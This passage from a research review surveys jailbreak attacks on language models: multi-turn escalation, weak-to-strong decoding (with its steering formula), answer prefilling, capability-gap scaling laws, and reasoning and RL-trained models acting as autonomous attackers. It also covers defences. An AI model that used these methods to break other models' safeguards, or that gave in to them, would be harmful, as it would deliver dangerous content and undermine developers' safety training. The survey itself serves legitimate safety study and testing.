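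The other test held X-Teaming's turns and retries constant and changed its planning. Success against GPT-4o was 54% with one fixed plan, 64% when an automatic rule chose among several plans, and 82% when a language model chose. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, the same changes raised success from 27% to 47%. Several parts of the planning changed at once, so the test does not show which helped. But success rose without a larger allowance of turns or retries, so the number of attempts alone cannot explain the gains.

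This doesn't mean a conversation always beats a good single prompt. *Not All Turns Matter* reports success rates for one run per request, including these on HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated single-turn attack, and gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo (single-turn) | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% | 64.2% | 34.6% |
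| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.8% | 10.7% | 40.9% |

The single-turn attack did best on two of the three models and almost completely failed on the third, where ActorAttack did about ten times as well. These tests gave Crescendo only five turns, half the original number, so they may understate how well it works. Even so, the results suggest that conversation is most useful against models whose training has made them resistant to single prompts.

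*MultiBreak* compared its conversations with single prompts that another automated attack wrote for the same harmful aims. With one attempt at each, the conversations succeeded more often. That result depends on the strength of the single-turn attack, and a six-turn conversation lets the attacker send more than one message, even if it counts as one attempt.

### Finding an attack and carrying it out

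An attacker may need many turns to discover what works but only a few to repeat it. In the effective-horizon tests by Wei and colleagues, about half of the messages were enough, on average, to repeat a successful five-turn attack by X-Teaming. This counts against the idea that a model's resistance weakens simply because a conversation gets longer. But half of five messages is two or three, so most of these attacks probably needed some conversation even when repeated. Failed attacks that had come close also needed some conversation. Wei and colleagues found that failed conversations whose best point scored 4 out of 5 needed an average of 73% of the messages if they had reached that point in two turns, and 53% if they had taken five.

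Earlier messages can even hinder the attacker. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues gave five more turns to attacks that had failed after five. They compared three starting points for the extra turns, using 159 HarmBench requests and six target models. The figures are average gains in the overall success rate, in percentage points.

| Where the attack resumed | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
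| The end of the failed conversation | +8.8 | +14.2 |
| Its best point, with all earlier messages | +10.5 | +14.2 |
| Its best point, with only the messages needed to reach it | +17.4 | +19.2 |

Removing part of the conversation history made the attacks stronger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a long history made a model more compliant. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, since finding the shorter history means sending messages to the target again and keeping a version that works.

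*Not All Turns Matter* removes one earlier turn at a time, keeps the rest of the conversation and generates a new final reply. In successful attacks, removing a turn made the final reply safe in 47.1% of cases and left it harmful in 52.9%. This roughly agrees with the effective-horizon result, which used a different method. The 47.1% may be too high, because a new reply can be safe by chance even if the missing turn was irrelevant. It may also be too low, because if two turns supply the same information and the attack needs only one of them, removing either one can leave the reply harmful.

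Removing a turn from a failed attack produced a harmful reply 5.9% of the time. In some of these cases, the removed turn may have made the target more likely to refuse. In others, the new reply may have been harmful by chance.

Both studies examine attacks in hindsight, so a turn that looks redundant may still have been essential to finding the attack. Copying a finished attack avoids most of that search, but a new harmful request may require a full search.

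### What happens inside the model

If a conversation only gave an attacker more attempts, earlier turns would be unlikely to change how a model processes the latest message. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) looked for such changes in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming to generate conversations about harmful and harmless subjects.

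At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Husieva and Alvarez averaged these for the harmful conversations and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. This gave them a direction in the space of hidden states, and they could score any other conversation by how far it lay along it. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

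The separation was weak early in the conversations and much stronger later, especially with Crescendo and ActorAttack. Deleting the earlier turns or pasting the whole conversation into a single message generally weakened it. The models' internal states therefore reflected the earlier turns as well as the latest message, and to some extent how the conversation was divided into turns.

Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough stand-in for refusal. This direction was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. So the attacks may work without removing the signs of harm from the model's hidden states, which can be clear even while the model continues to answer.

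An earlier study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that the hidden states for the model's own replies looked more and more benign as a Crescendo conversation went on, according to Husieva and Alvarez's summary. Single-prompt versions of the conversations produced similar states, which suggests that the content mattered more than its division into turns. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Husieva and Alvarez's own finding, because they looked at the end of the attacker's message and the earlier study looked at the model's replies. A model's hidden states could mark a request as harmful even if its reply then resembles harmless text. The earlier study covered only five handwritten attacks on one model.

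Neither result shows that these internal changes cause jailbreaks. Husieva and Alvarez describe their analysis as correlational and suggest that later messages may be easier to classify simply because they are more explicit. To test for a cause, researchers would have to alter the hidden states during a conversation and see whether the model's answers changed.

### Two models that start level

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), a study of medical chatbots, provides some of the clearest evidence that extra attempts don't fully explain why multi-turn attacks succeed. It turned 466 patient questions with a risk of unsafe answers into four-turn conversations. The first turn was always the original question, and an attacker model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the conversation and wrote three follow-up messages. The table shows the share of replies at each turn that the judge scored as unsafe.

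| Target | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The difference at turn 1 was not statistically significant. By turn 4, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often.

If each turn were an independent attempt, the rate of unsafe replies would stay about the same from turn to turn, and only the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply would grow. Neither model followed that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have become more likely to treat the user's messages as manipulation as the pressure continued. It explicitly described them that way in 0.9% of its replies at turn 1 and 38.8% at turn 4. However, a low rate of unsafe replies at turn 4 does not undo an unsafe reply at turn 1. If one unsafe reply counts as a failure, at least 31.8% of the conversations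 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed.

The choice of follow-up messages also mattered. Sheoran and Hao tested three four-turn attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The unsafe rate at turn 4 was 58.6% with a fixed set of follow-ups, 59.7% when a model reworded each message but kept the same sequence of tactics, and 78.8% when the attacker could choose its own tactics. The number of attempts cannot account for the 19-point difference between the last two, since it was the same in both.

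Simple persistence worked well in this study too. About half of the attacker's messages at turn 2 only restated the request in general terms, yet GPT-4.1-mini often gave unsafe answers to them. Persistence barely worked in the tests by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, but the medical study used another model and a lower threshold, 3 out of 5, so partly unsafe advice counted as a success. A chatbot might also answer many of the medical study's questions badly without any attack. For questions that ask for a diagnosis, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate was already 69.7% at turn 1.

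The large jump at turn 2 could come from the message's wording, the conversation history, or both. The turn 1 message was an ordinary question, while a model generated the turn 2 message to elicit a harmful answer. Sending the second message by itself in a new chat would show how much each factor contributed. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o-mini was both attacker and judge, and as judge it saw only the latest message and reply.

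Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance also depended on the attacker. When Sheoran and Hao had another copy of the model write the messages, the target's unsafe rate rose from 32.8% at turn 1 to 49.4% at turn 2, instead of falling. The later turns of that test are unreliable because the attacking copy increasingly refused to write the messages, and the software passed its refusals to the target as if they were part of the attack.

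## Using small models to steer a large model's word choices

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking originally meant changing a large model's answer one token at a time, using the probabilities that two small models assign to each token. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), first posted in January 2024, describes the method. The attacker states the harmful request plainly, and a small model that no longer refuses steers the large one toward answering. Researchers now also use the term for a different technique, in which weaker models write attack messages.

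### Refusal in the first few tokens

Zhao and colleagues began by comparing a safe model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with an unsafe copy that they had trained on harmful questions and answers. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the same preceding text and measured how far their probabilities for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

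P(y) and Q(y) are the safe and unsafe models' probabilities for token y, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models assign every token the same probability. Averaged over 500 samples, it was highest at the start of the answer and then fell. Once an answer had a harmful beginning, the safe model tended to continue much as the unsafe one would.

Llama-2-13B-Chat differed more from the unsafe 7B model than the safe 7B model did. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that stronger models resist better, but a simpler explanation is that the two 7B models share almost all of their training.

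Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found independent evidence of the same pattern. They took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, and made its answers start with a stock refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Much of the difference between a safe and an unsafe Llama 2 seems to come from how their answers start.

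Training can make a whole harmful reply very unlikely by making only its first token unlikely, so later tokens need little change. Qi and colleagues add that people rarely write training examples in which an answer starts to help and then refuses. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it also rarely produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that after the first words of a refusal, the rest is already probable, so the training signal at later positions is small.

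The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the evidence covers selected models and does not show that safety is merely a filter added on top.

### The formula and an example

The attacker gives all three models the same request and the same answer so far, then combines their probabilities for each possible next token y:

p_new(y) = (1/Z) × p_large(y) × [p_unsafe(y) / p_safe(y)]^α

p_unsafe and p_safe come from the two small models, and α sets the strength of the steering. Dividing by Z, the sum of the products for all tokens, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Software then uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

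The ratio raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the unsafe model than under the safe one. Because the small models are otherwise alike, their other tendencies mostly cancel out, leaving mainly the effect of removing the safety training.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer, and α is 1.

| | Refuse | Comply |
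|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Small safe model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Small unsafe model | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ratio of unsafe to safe | 0.053 | 19 |
| Large model × ratio | 0.047 | 1.9 |
| Divided by Z (1.947) | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The large model's chance of complying rises from 10% to about 98%. If it started at 0.1%, the same small models would raise it to only about 27%, or about 87% with α set to 1.5.

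Later in the answer, the small models have much less influence. Suppose the large model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the small safe model gives 0.50 and 0.50, and the small unsafe model gives 0.52 and 0.48. The unsafe-to-safe ratios are 1.04 and 0.96, which raise the large model's probability for the first word only from 80% to about 81%. As the ratios approach 1, the word choices depend more and more on the large model's own probabilities.

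### Results on models from 2023

Zhao and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models to steer five open-weight models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. They judged success by phrase-matching. The table shows their results on AdvBench.

| Target | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
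| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100.0% |

Success rates on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions, were 99% or 100%. But three of the five models answered most requests without any attack, so only the two Llama 2 models are a demanding test. In a later experiment on Llama 3 70B, the attack succeeded on over 95% of the MaliciousInstruct questions.

Measured by phrase-matching, trying 20 temperature settings and keeping the best reply had an 80.3% success rate on AdvBench against Llama 2 70B, without using any small models. GPT-4 rated those replies an average of 1.75 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.07 for the weak-to-strong attack. But a high rating doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In one published example about tax fraud, the excerpt from a reply rated 5 mostly explains that people commit it by filing a false return or not filing one.

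The small unsafe models answered 96.5% to 99.6% of the AdvBench requests on their own, so an attacker gains little from steering a large model unless the large model gives better answers. GPT-4 rated the steered Llama 2 70B's answers as more harmful than the small unsafe model's, with scores of 4.07 and 3.47.

Mathematics is a cleaner test because answers are either right or wrong. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) used a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained to refuse maths questions. They steered only the first 40 tokens of its answers with a pair of 8-billion-parameter models. On competition problems of medium difficulty, the steered model answered 51% correctly, against 37% for the small unrestricted model alone and 52% for the original 70B model. This is good evidence that the large model supplies most of the ability once it starts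 answering. The result may not carry over fully to harmful requests, since a refusal to do maths is probably easier to undo than a developer's full safety training.

### What the attacker needs, and what they gain

The attacker needs the target's token probabilities at every step and must be able to make the target continue from a token the attacker chooses. An ordinary chat website allows neither. Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker runs the target on their own hardware. They suggest the method could extend to closed models that reveal some probabilities, but they did not test this. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, says attacks of this type may weaken when an interface hides such information.

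The three models also need matching vocabularies. If a token stands for "sure" in one model and "river" in another, multiplying their probabilities is meaningless. Zhao and colleagues mention techniques for matching different vocabularies, but Lu and colleagues list a shared vocabulary as a requirement of their approach. Attackers would therefore usually look for a small model from the same family as the target.

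An attacker who already has a model's weights could train its refusals away, but Zhao and colleagues argue that training a 70-billion-parameter model takes far more computing resources than running it. Their attack requires training only a 7B model, on 100 harmful examples, and running two 7B models alongside the large one adds about 20% to the computation. With two 1.3B models, the added computation falls to about 3.7%, and the success rate against Llama 2 70B falls to 74.0%. An attacker can skip the training by using a base model as the unsafe one, but then the attack succeeded on only 35% to 40% of requests.

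The argument that steering a large model takes less compute than training it is reasonable but limited. Removing refusals by training takes very few steps. In tests by Qi and colleagues, six updates raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Training also happens only once, while an attacker who steers a model has to run the small models for every answer. Zhao and colleagues found that their attack matched or beat direct training on success rate, but they made this comparison only on 13B models, which take much less compute to train than 70B models. The attack makes most sense for someone who can run a large model but doesn't have the compute to train it.

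### A weak defence and a harder target

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B for 100 steps to make the answers in 200 harmful question-and-answer pairs less probable. The model kept nearly all of its general ability. Success rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points for attacks that search over sampling settings, but by only 5 to 10 points for the weak-to-strong attack. One likely reason is that the defence changes only the large model, so the attacker still controls both small models and can raise α to compensate.

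The original formula has worked less well against newer safety training. When Lu and colleagues retested it on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, it succeeded on fewer than 30% of requests. They show that the formula, with α set to 1, belongs to a wider family of rules for combining the three models' predictions. It is the best rule under one standard measure of prediction error if the small models meet some idealised conditions.

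The formula can be unstable. If the safe model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the unsafe model gives it one in 100,000, the ratio is ten, even though the token is very unlikely under both models. Lu and colleagues devised a variant that limits this effect, and it jailbroke gpt-oss-120b about as often as the small unsafe model answered on its own. The original attack's low score therefore reflects a weakness in the formula more than the target's robustness.

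### Prefilled answers on newer models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also prefill its answer, which means writing the first words and letting the model continue. Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as an automated variant of prefilling. Prefilling doesn't require token probabilities or matching vocabularies, so it is a simple way to test whether newer models still depend on their first few tokens.

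*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using 23 types of prefill with five versions of each. A reply counted as a success only if both judge models rated it as strong help.

The most effective type of prefill worked on between 74% and over 90% of requests for five of the six large, recent models highlighted, and on about 32% for the sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking. These rates count a request as a success if any of the type's five versions worked. If success on any of the 115 attempts counted, the rate approached 100% on nearly every model and reached 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

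The study also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so prefilling added fairly little beyond repetition. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently, so most of the attack's success on them came from the prefill.

These results suggest that refusal depends on more than the first few tokens. A generic opening that agreed to help worked on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six models. Openings that named the subject of the request averaged 47.1%, and the most effective type averaged 73.7%. Many newer models can apparently recover from a short, compliant opening but do worse when the opening is more elaborate.

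Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, gave mixed results. Struppek and colleagues got at least one attempt to work on only 25% of requests when they prefilled the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, but on at least 99% when they bypassed it. Bypassing the reasoning also lowered the model's maths scores by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all types of prefill. Several other models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in their final answers. The study counts these as successes, which is fair if the attacker can read the reasoning.

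Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model released in April 2026. Without an attack, the model refused all 100 AdvBench requests. Prefilling a fixed opening succeeded on 19% of them, and an opening written for each request succeeded on 56%. Adding forged reasoning to the request-specific opening raised success to 76%, though forged reasoning alone never worked. Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model whose interface accepted prefills at the time, complied with at most 1% of requests in every condition. Language models are therefore not inevitably vulnerable to prefilling, but this result doesn't show which part of Haiku's training or surrounding software made the difference.

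*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that small open-weight models still represented a request as harmful internally when a prefill made them comply. Adding the internal signal for harm back over the first half of a short stretch of the answer raised refusals to 42%. Refusals reached only 9% when the signal was added just at the first position, and 6% when it was added over the second half, even at double strength. Refusal in these models seems to depend on a window of several early tokens. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) likewise found that the internal signal for refusal faded to the level of a harmless request by the end of a prefill, while the signal for harm remained detectable.

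Developers can train models to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples of such recoveries. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, depending on the length of the prefill, though the model remained vulnerable to training on harmful examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training method also made harmful text much less probable at tokens 20 to 100 of an answer and improved resistance to prefills.

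Other defences work while the model is writing. Yang and colleagues propose restoring the fading refusal signal, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) re-inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which prompts the model to reassess the request partway through its answer. A company can use either defence on a model it hosts, but someone running a private copy can leave it out. Hosts can also refuse all prefills, and Brůna and colleagues report that providers of closed models increasingly do.

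## When a weaker model writes the attack

A weaker model can also attack a stronger one through ordinary messages, without seeing any token probabilities. It can make a harmful request persuasively without knowing the answer, so its lack of knowledge may not matter. But a more capable target may be better at recognising what the attacker wants.

In the largest experiment on this question, weaker attackers usually did badly against stronger targets. But those attackers were general-purpose models following instructions, and small models trained to jailbreak other models have done much better.

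### A test of more than 600 pairs

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested 22 attacker models and 29 targets in more than 600 combinations. The attackers were open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They first trained the refusals out of every attacker, using about 1,500 harmful examples, because many models refuse to help jailbreak another model. A poor result should therefore reflect an attacker's lack of skill rather than its refusal to help.

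The attackers used four methods on the first 50 requests in HarmBench. PAIR and TAP search for one effective prompt, PAP rewrites the request using human persuasion techniques, and Crescendo escalates over a conversation. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and each attacker-target pair's score came from its most successful method. These rules favour the attacker, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. HarmBench's classifier, which played no part in the attacks, judged the replies.

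An attacker's average success rate rose roughly in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The rank correlation was above 0.84. A better judge did not make up for a weak attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge that guided PAIR, stronger judges were better at picking the best prompt, but the success rate over 25 attempts barely changed.

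### The capability gap as a formula

The simplest way to compare two models would be to subtract one test score from the other. But that would treat a rise from 50% to 55% like a rise from 94% to 99%, which removes five-sixths of the remaining errors. Panfilov and colleagues instead use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]

The capability gap, δ, is then

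δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

where a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, written as proportions. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is stronger.

For each target, they fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the attack success rate (ASR):

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

Converted back to an ordinary success rate, this becomes

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b))

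The result is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when success is very rare or almost certain and steep in between. The slope, k, sets how sharply success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equal. Across targets, excluding Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B, the medians were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. At the median slope, widening the gap by one unit in the attacker's favour multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

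The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The table applies the median curve to an attacker with that score, using example target scores.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

On the median curve, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on fewer than a third of requests, even with up to 25 attempts at each.

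### Whether capability protects the target

A curve for a single target can't show that the target's capability matters, because the target's score is the same in every pair and the gap changes only when the attacker does. Testing the effect of the target's capability requires comparing different targets.

For that comparison, Panfilov and colleagues took the highest success rate that any attacker reached against each target. This rate fell as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose, gradually at first and then quickly once the target's score passed the strongest attacker's. An S-shaped curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83).

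That figure excludes four of the 29 targets: the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B. All four resisted attacks far better than their test scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Llama 3 8B's developer had trained it to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

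The exceptions show that heavy safety training can protect a fairly weak model, so safety training may also explain part of the trend. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into making them refuse. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure that work directly, for example by the computation spent on it, but developers rarely disclose this.

When fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets, the curve closely matched the success rates against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The closed models all outscored every attacker, so this result supports only the lower part of the curve.

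### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues predict that any attacker of fixed ability, including a human, will become less effective as models improve. The argument depends on four premises:

1. *Success depends on the attacker's ability relative to the target's.* The experiment supports this for language models using the same four methods, although safety training also matters.
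2. *The same relationship will hold for more capable models.* This is an extrapolation. If developers adopted safeguards as strong as those of the early Llama models, human attackers would lose effectiveness sooner. If developers neglected safety training, it would happen later or not at all.
3. *A human attacker performs like a language model with the same test score.* The forecast assigns humans an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, but the study had no human attackers.
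4. *Human ability stays fixed.* Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can reuse an exploit they discovered on another request. People can also get help from newer models.

With the median curve, a human attacker would succeed on about 64% of requests against a target that scores 80%, 31% against one that scores 89.8%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%.

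The direction of the forecast is more credible than its numbers, and the last of these figures deserves little confidence. Near the top of the scale, small differences in test scores have very large effects on the logit. If a target improves from 97% to 99%, the formula cuts the attacker's predicted odds of success by a factor of about seven, while an improvement from 50% to 52% cuts them by only about 13%. A few ambiguous test questions could decide whether a model scores 97% or 99%, and they would have little to do with how well it resists manipulation.

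The third premise seems the weakest, because a multiple-choice test does not measure persuasion. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro and less with their scores on the science and technology parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers use psychological insight. But capable models score well on nearly every part of the test, so all the correlations were high, and they don't show what makes an attacker effective.

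Human expertise still helped in August 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared combinations of jailbreak techniques chosen by experts with combinations found by random search. The experts' combinations had higher average success rates against every model, and the gains were usually largest where safeguards were already weak. Random search is a weak baseline, though, and the comparison doesn't show how experts would compare with a good attacker model.

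A deployed model may stay the same for months while attackers gain access to better models, which shifts the gap in their favour. The curve implies that attacks then become more likely to succeed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing products whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

### Weaker attackers against 2026 models

Wei and colleagues provide an informal check on how much the target matters when the attacker stays the same. They used Qwen2.5-32B to run X-Teaming for five turns on 159 HarmBench requests.

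| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% |

The newer models generally resisted the attacks better, but the attacker still succeeded on nearly half the requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna is probably too large for general capability alone to explain. Wei and colleagues don't report the models' MMLU-Pro scores, so these results can't be placed exactly on the curve.

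*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open-weight Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters with their refusals removed. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful.

| Target | TAP (search over many prompts) | PAP (one persuasive rewrite) |
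|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% |

We would expect these low rates from the curve when the target is much stronger than the attacker. Even so, TAP drew between 393 and 685 harmful answers from each model without a human writing the prompts.

The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is harder to reconcile with a simple capability trend. PAP succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker for that test, which may explain some of the increase. But a generally better attacker should have helped PAP and TAP by a similar factor, and TAP's success rate rose only by a factor of about 1.7. Fable 5.1 was probably easier to persuade, and rerunning the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would test this.

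### Reasoning models as attackers

Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers elaborate methods to follow. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, asked whether reasoning models could plan an attack with much less help. Four reasoning models each attacked nine target models in ten-turn conversations, using a set of 70 harmful requests. The attackers' instructions suggested persuasive tactics and ways of handling refusals. A brief order to jailbreak the target, without this advice, did not seem to work.

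Three judge models rated the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that received the top score in at least one of the 36 attacker–target pairings, not the chance that a typical attack works.

The rates for individual attackers are more informative, though a request still counts as a success if the attack worked on any of the nine targets.

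| Attacker | Requests with a top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% |

Results also varied widely between targets. The share of requests on which at least one attacker got a top score was 90% against DeepSeek-V3, 61.4% against GPT-4o and 2.9% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The last figure represents two requests, and Hagendorff and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8%.

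Qwen3 235B's poor result shows that a large reasoning model can be a bad attacker. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Hagendorff and colleagues had not removed the attackers' refusals, so their results depend on willingness to attack as well as skill. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes withdrew from the conversation after recognising that it had succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues tried to keep willingness from affecting their results.

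To test whether reasoning was necessary, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Only four of 900 replies (0.4%) got the top score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the subject of the request. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but results from one non-reasoning attacker are weak evidence for this. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers came from older, mostly non-reasoning model families and often succeeded with methods such as TAP. Reasoning may partly replace a structured method, since a reasoning model can do more of the planning itself.

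The study is consistent with the capability curve. Hagendorff and colleagues describe their targets as mostly less capable models from earlier generations, with some from the same generation as the attackers. They mainly warn of "alignment regression", in which newer models can undermine the safeguards of older ones. The curve also predicts this, because a stronger attacker is more likely to succeed against an unchanged target.

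### Better methods for the same attacker

A better method can also help a weak attacker. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one called R³. Like Crescendo, it deletes failed exchanges from the target's conversation, but it also gives the attacker a short record of what went wrong.

A smaller Mistral model using R³ succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o within five runs. A larger Mistral model's best result was 15.6% using Crescendo, ActorAttack or GOAT, another automated multi-turn method. Every run allowed up to 20 messages to the target.

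The attacker's memory of its failures seems to matter most. In tests on two of the targets, R³ succeeded on an average of 51.1% of requests within five runs, but only 36.1% when the attacker also lost its record of the deleted exchanges.

R³ raised the success rate, but a more capable attacker still had an advantage. When both attackers used R³, the larger model did better than the smaller one on four of the six HarmBench targets, tied on one and did worse on one. The exact rates are uncertain because the same judge model guided the attacks and decided whether they had succeeded, and because all six targets were older models.

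### Small models trained to attack

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The model writes many attacks, software tries them on a training target, and training makes the model more likely to write the more successful kinds. This can greatly improve the model's skill at jailbreaking without making it much better at answering academic questions.

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of only 3 billion parameters to conduct conversations of up to five turns. Earlier training methods rewarded each message for the harmfulness of the next reply, which undervalues a harmless question that prepares for a later one. TROJail rewards the attacker for the final result and gives smaller rewards during the conversation for avoiding refusals and for moving the replies closer to the subject of the request.

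Xiong and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of four targets with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across three sets of requests not used in training, the attackers succeeded within three attempts on an average of 86.2% of requests. X-Teaming, which used no such training, averaged 73.1%. Attackers rewarded only for the final result reached 81.4%, so most of the improvement over X-Teaming did not depend on the other rewards Xiong and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues later retrained TROJail attackers, giving early messages less credit for the final result if the attack could work without them. This raised success rates by another 6.9 percentage points on average without a larger attacker.

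*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of a weak attacker against a stronger target. Its 8-billion-parameter attacker writes all its messages before the conversation begins. Feng and colleagues argue that this simplifies the search and stops the target's cautious replies from steering the attack onto a harmless subject. The attacker is rewarded in training for final answers that are harmful, detailed and relevant to the original request. When it was rewarded only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, so the targets never refused and no attack succeeded.

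Feng and colleagues trained SEMA's attacker against Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on other models with one attempt per request. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 70.6% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 79.8% against GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. GPT-4.1-mini was not a training target, but it had scored replies during training. SEMA's average success rate of 80.1% on AdvBench is less convincing because the attacker trained on 80% of those requests.

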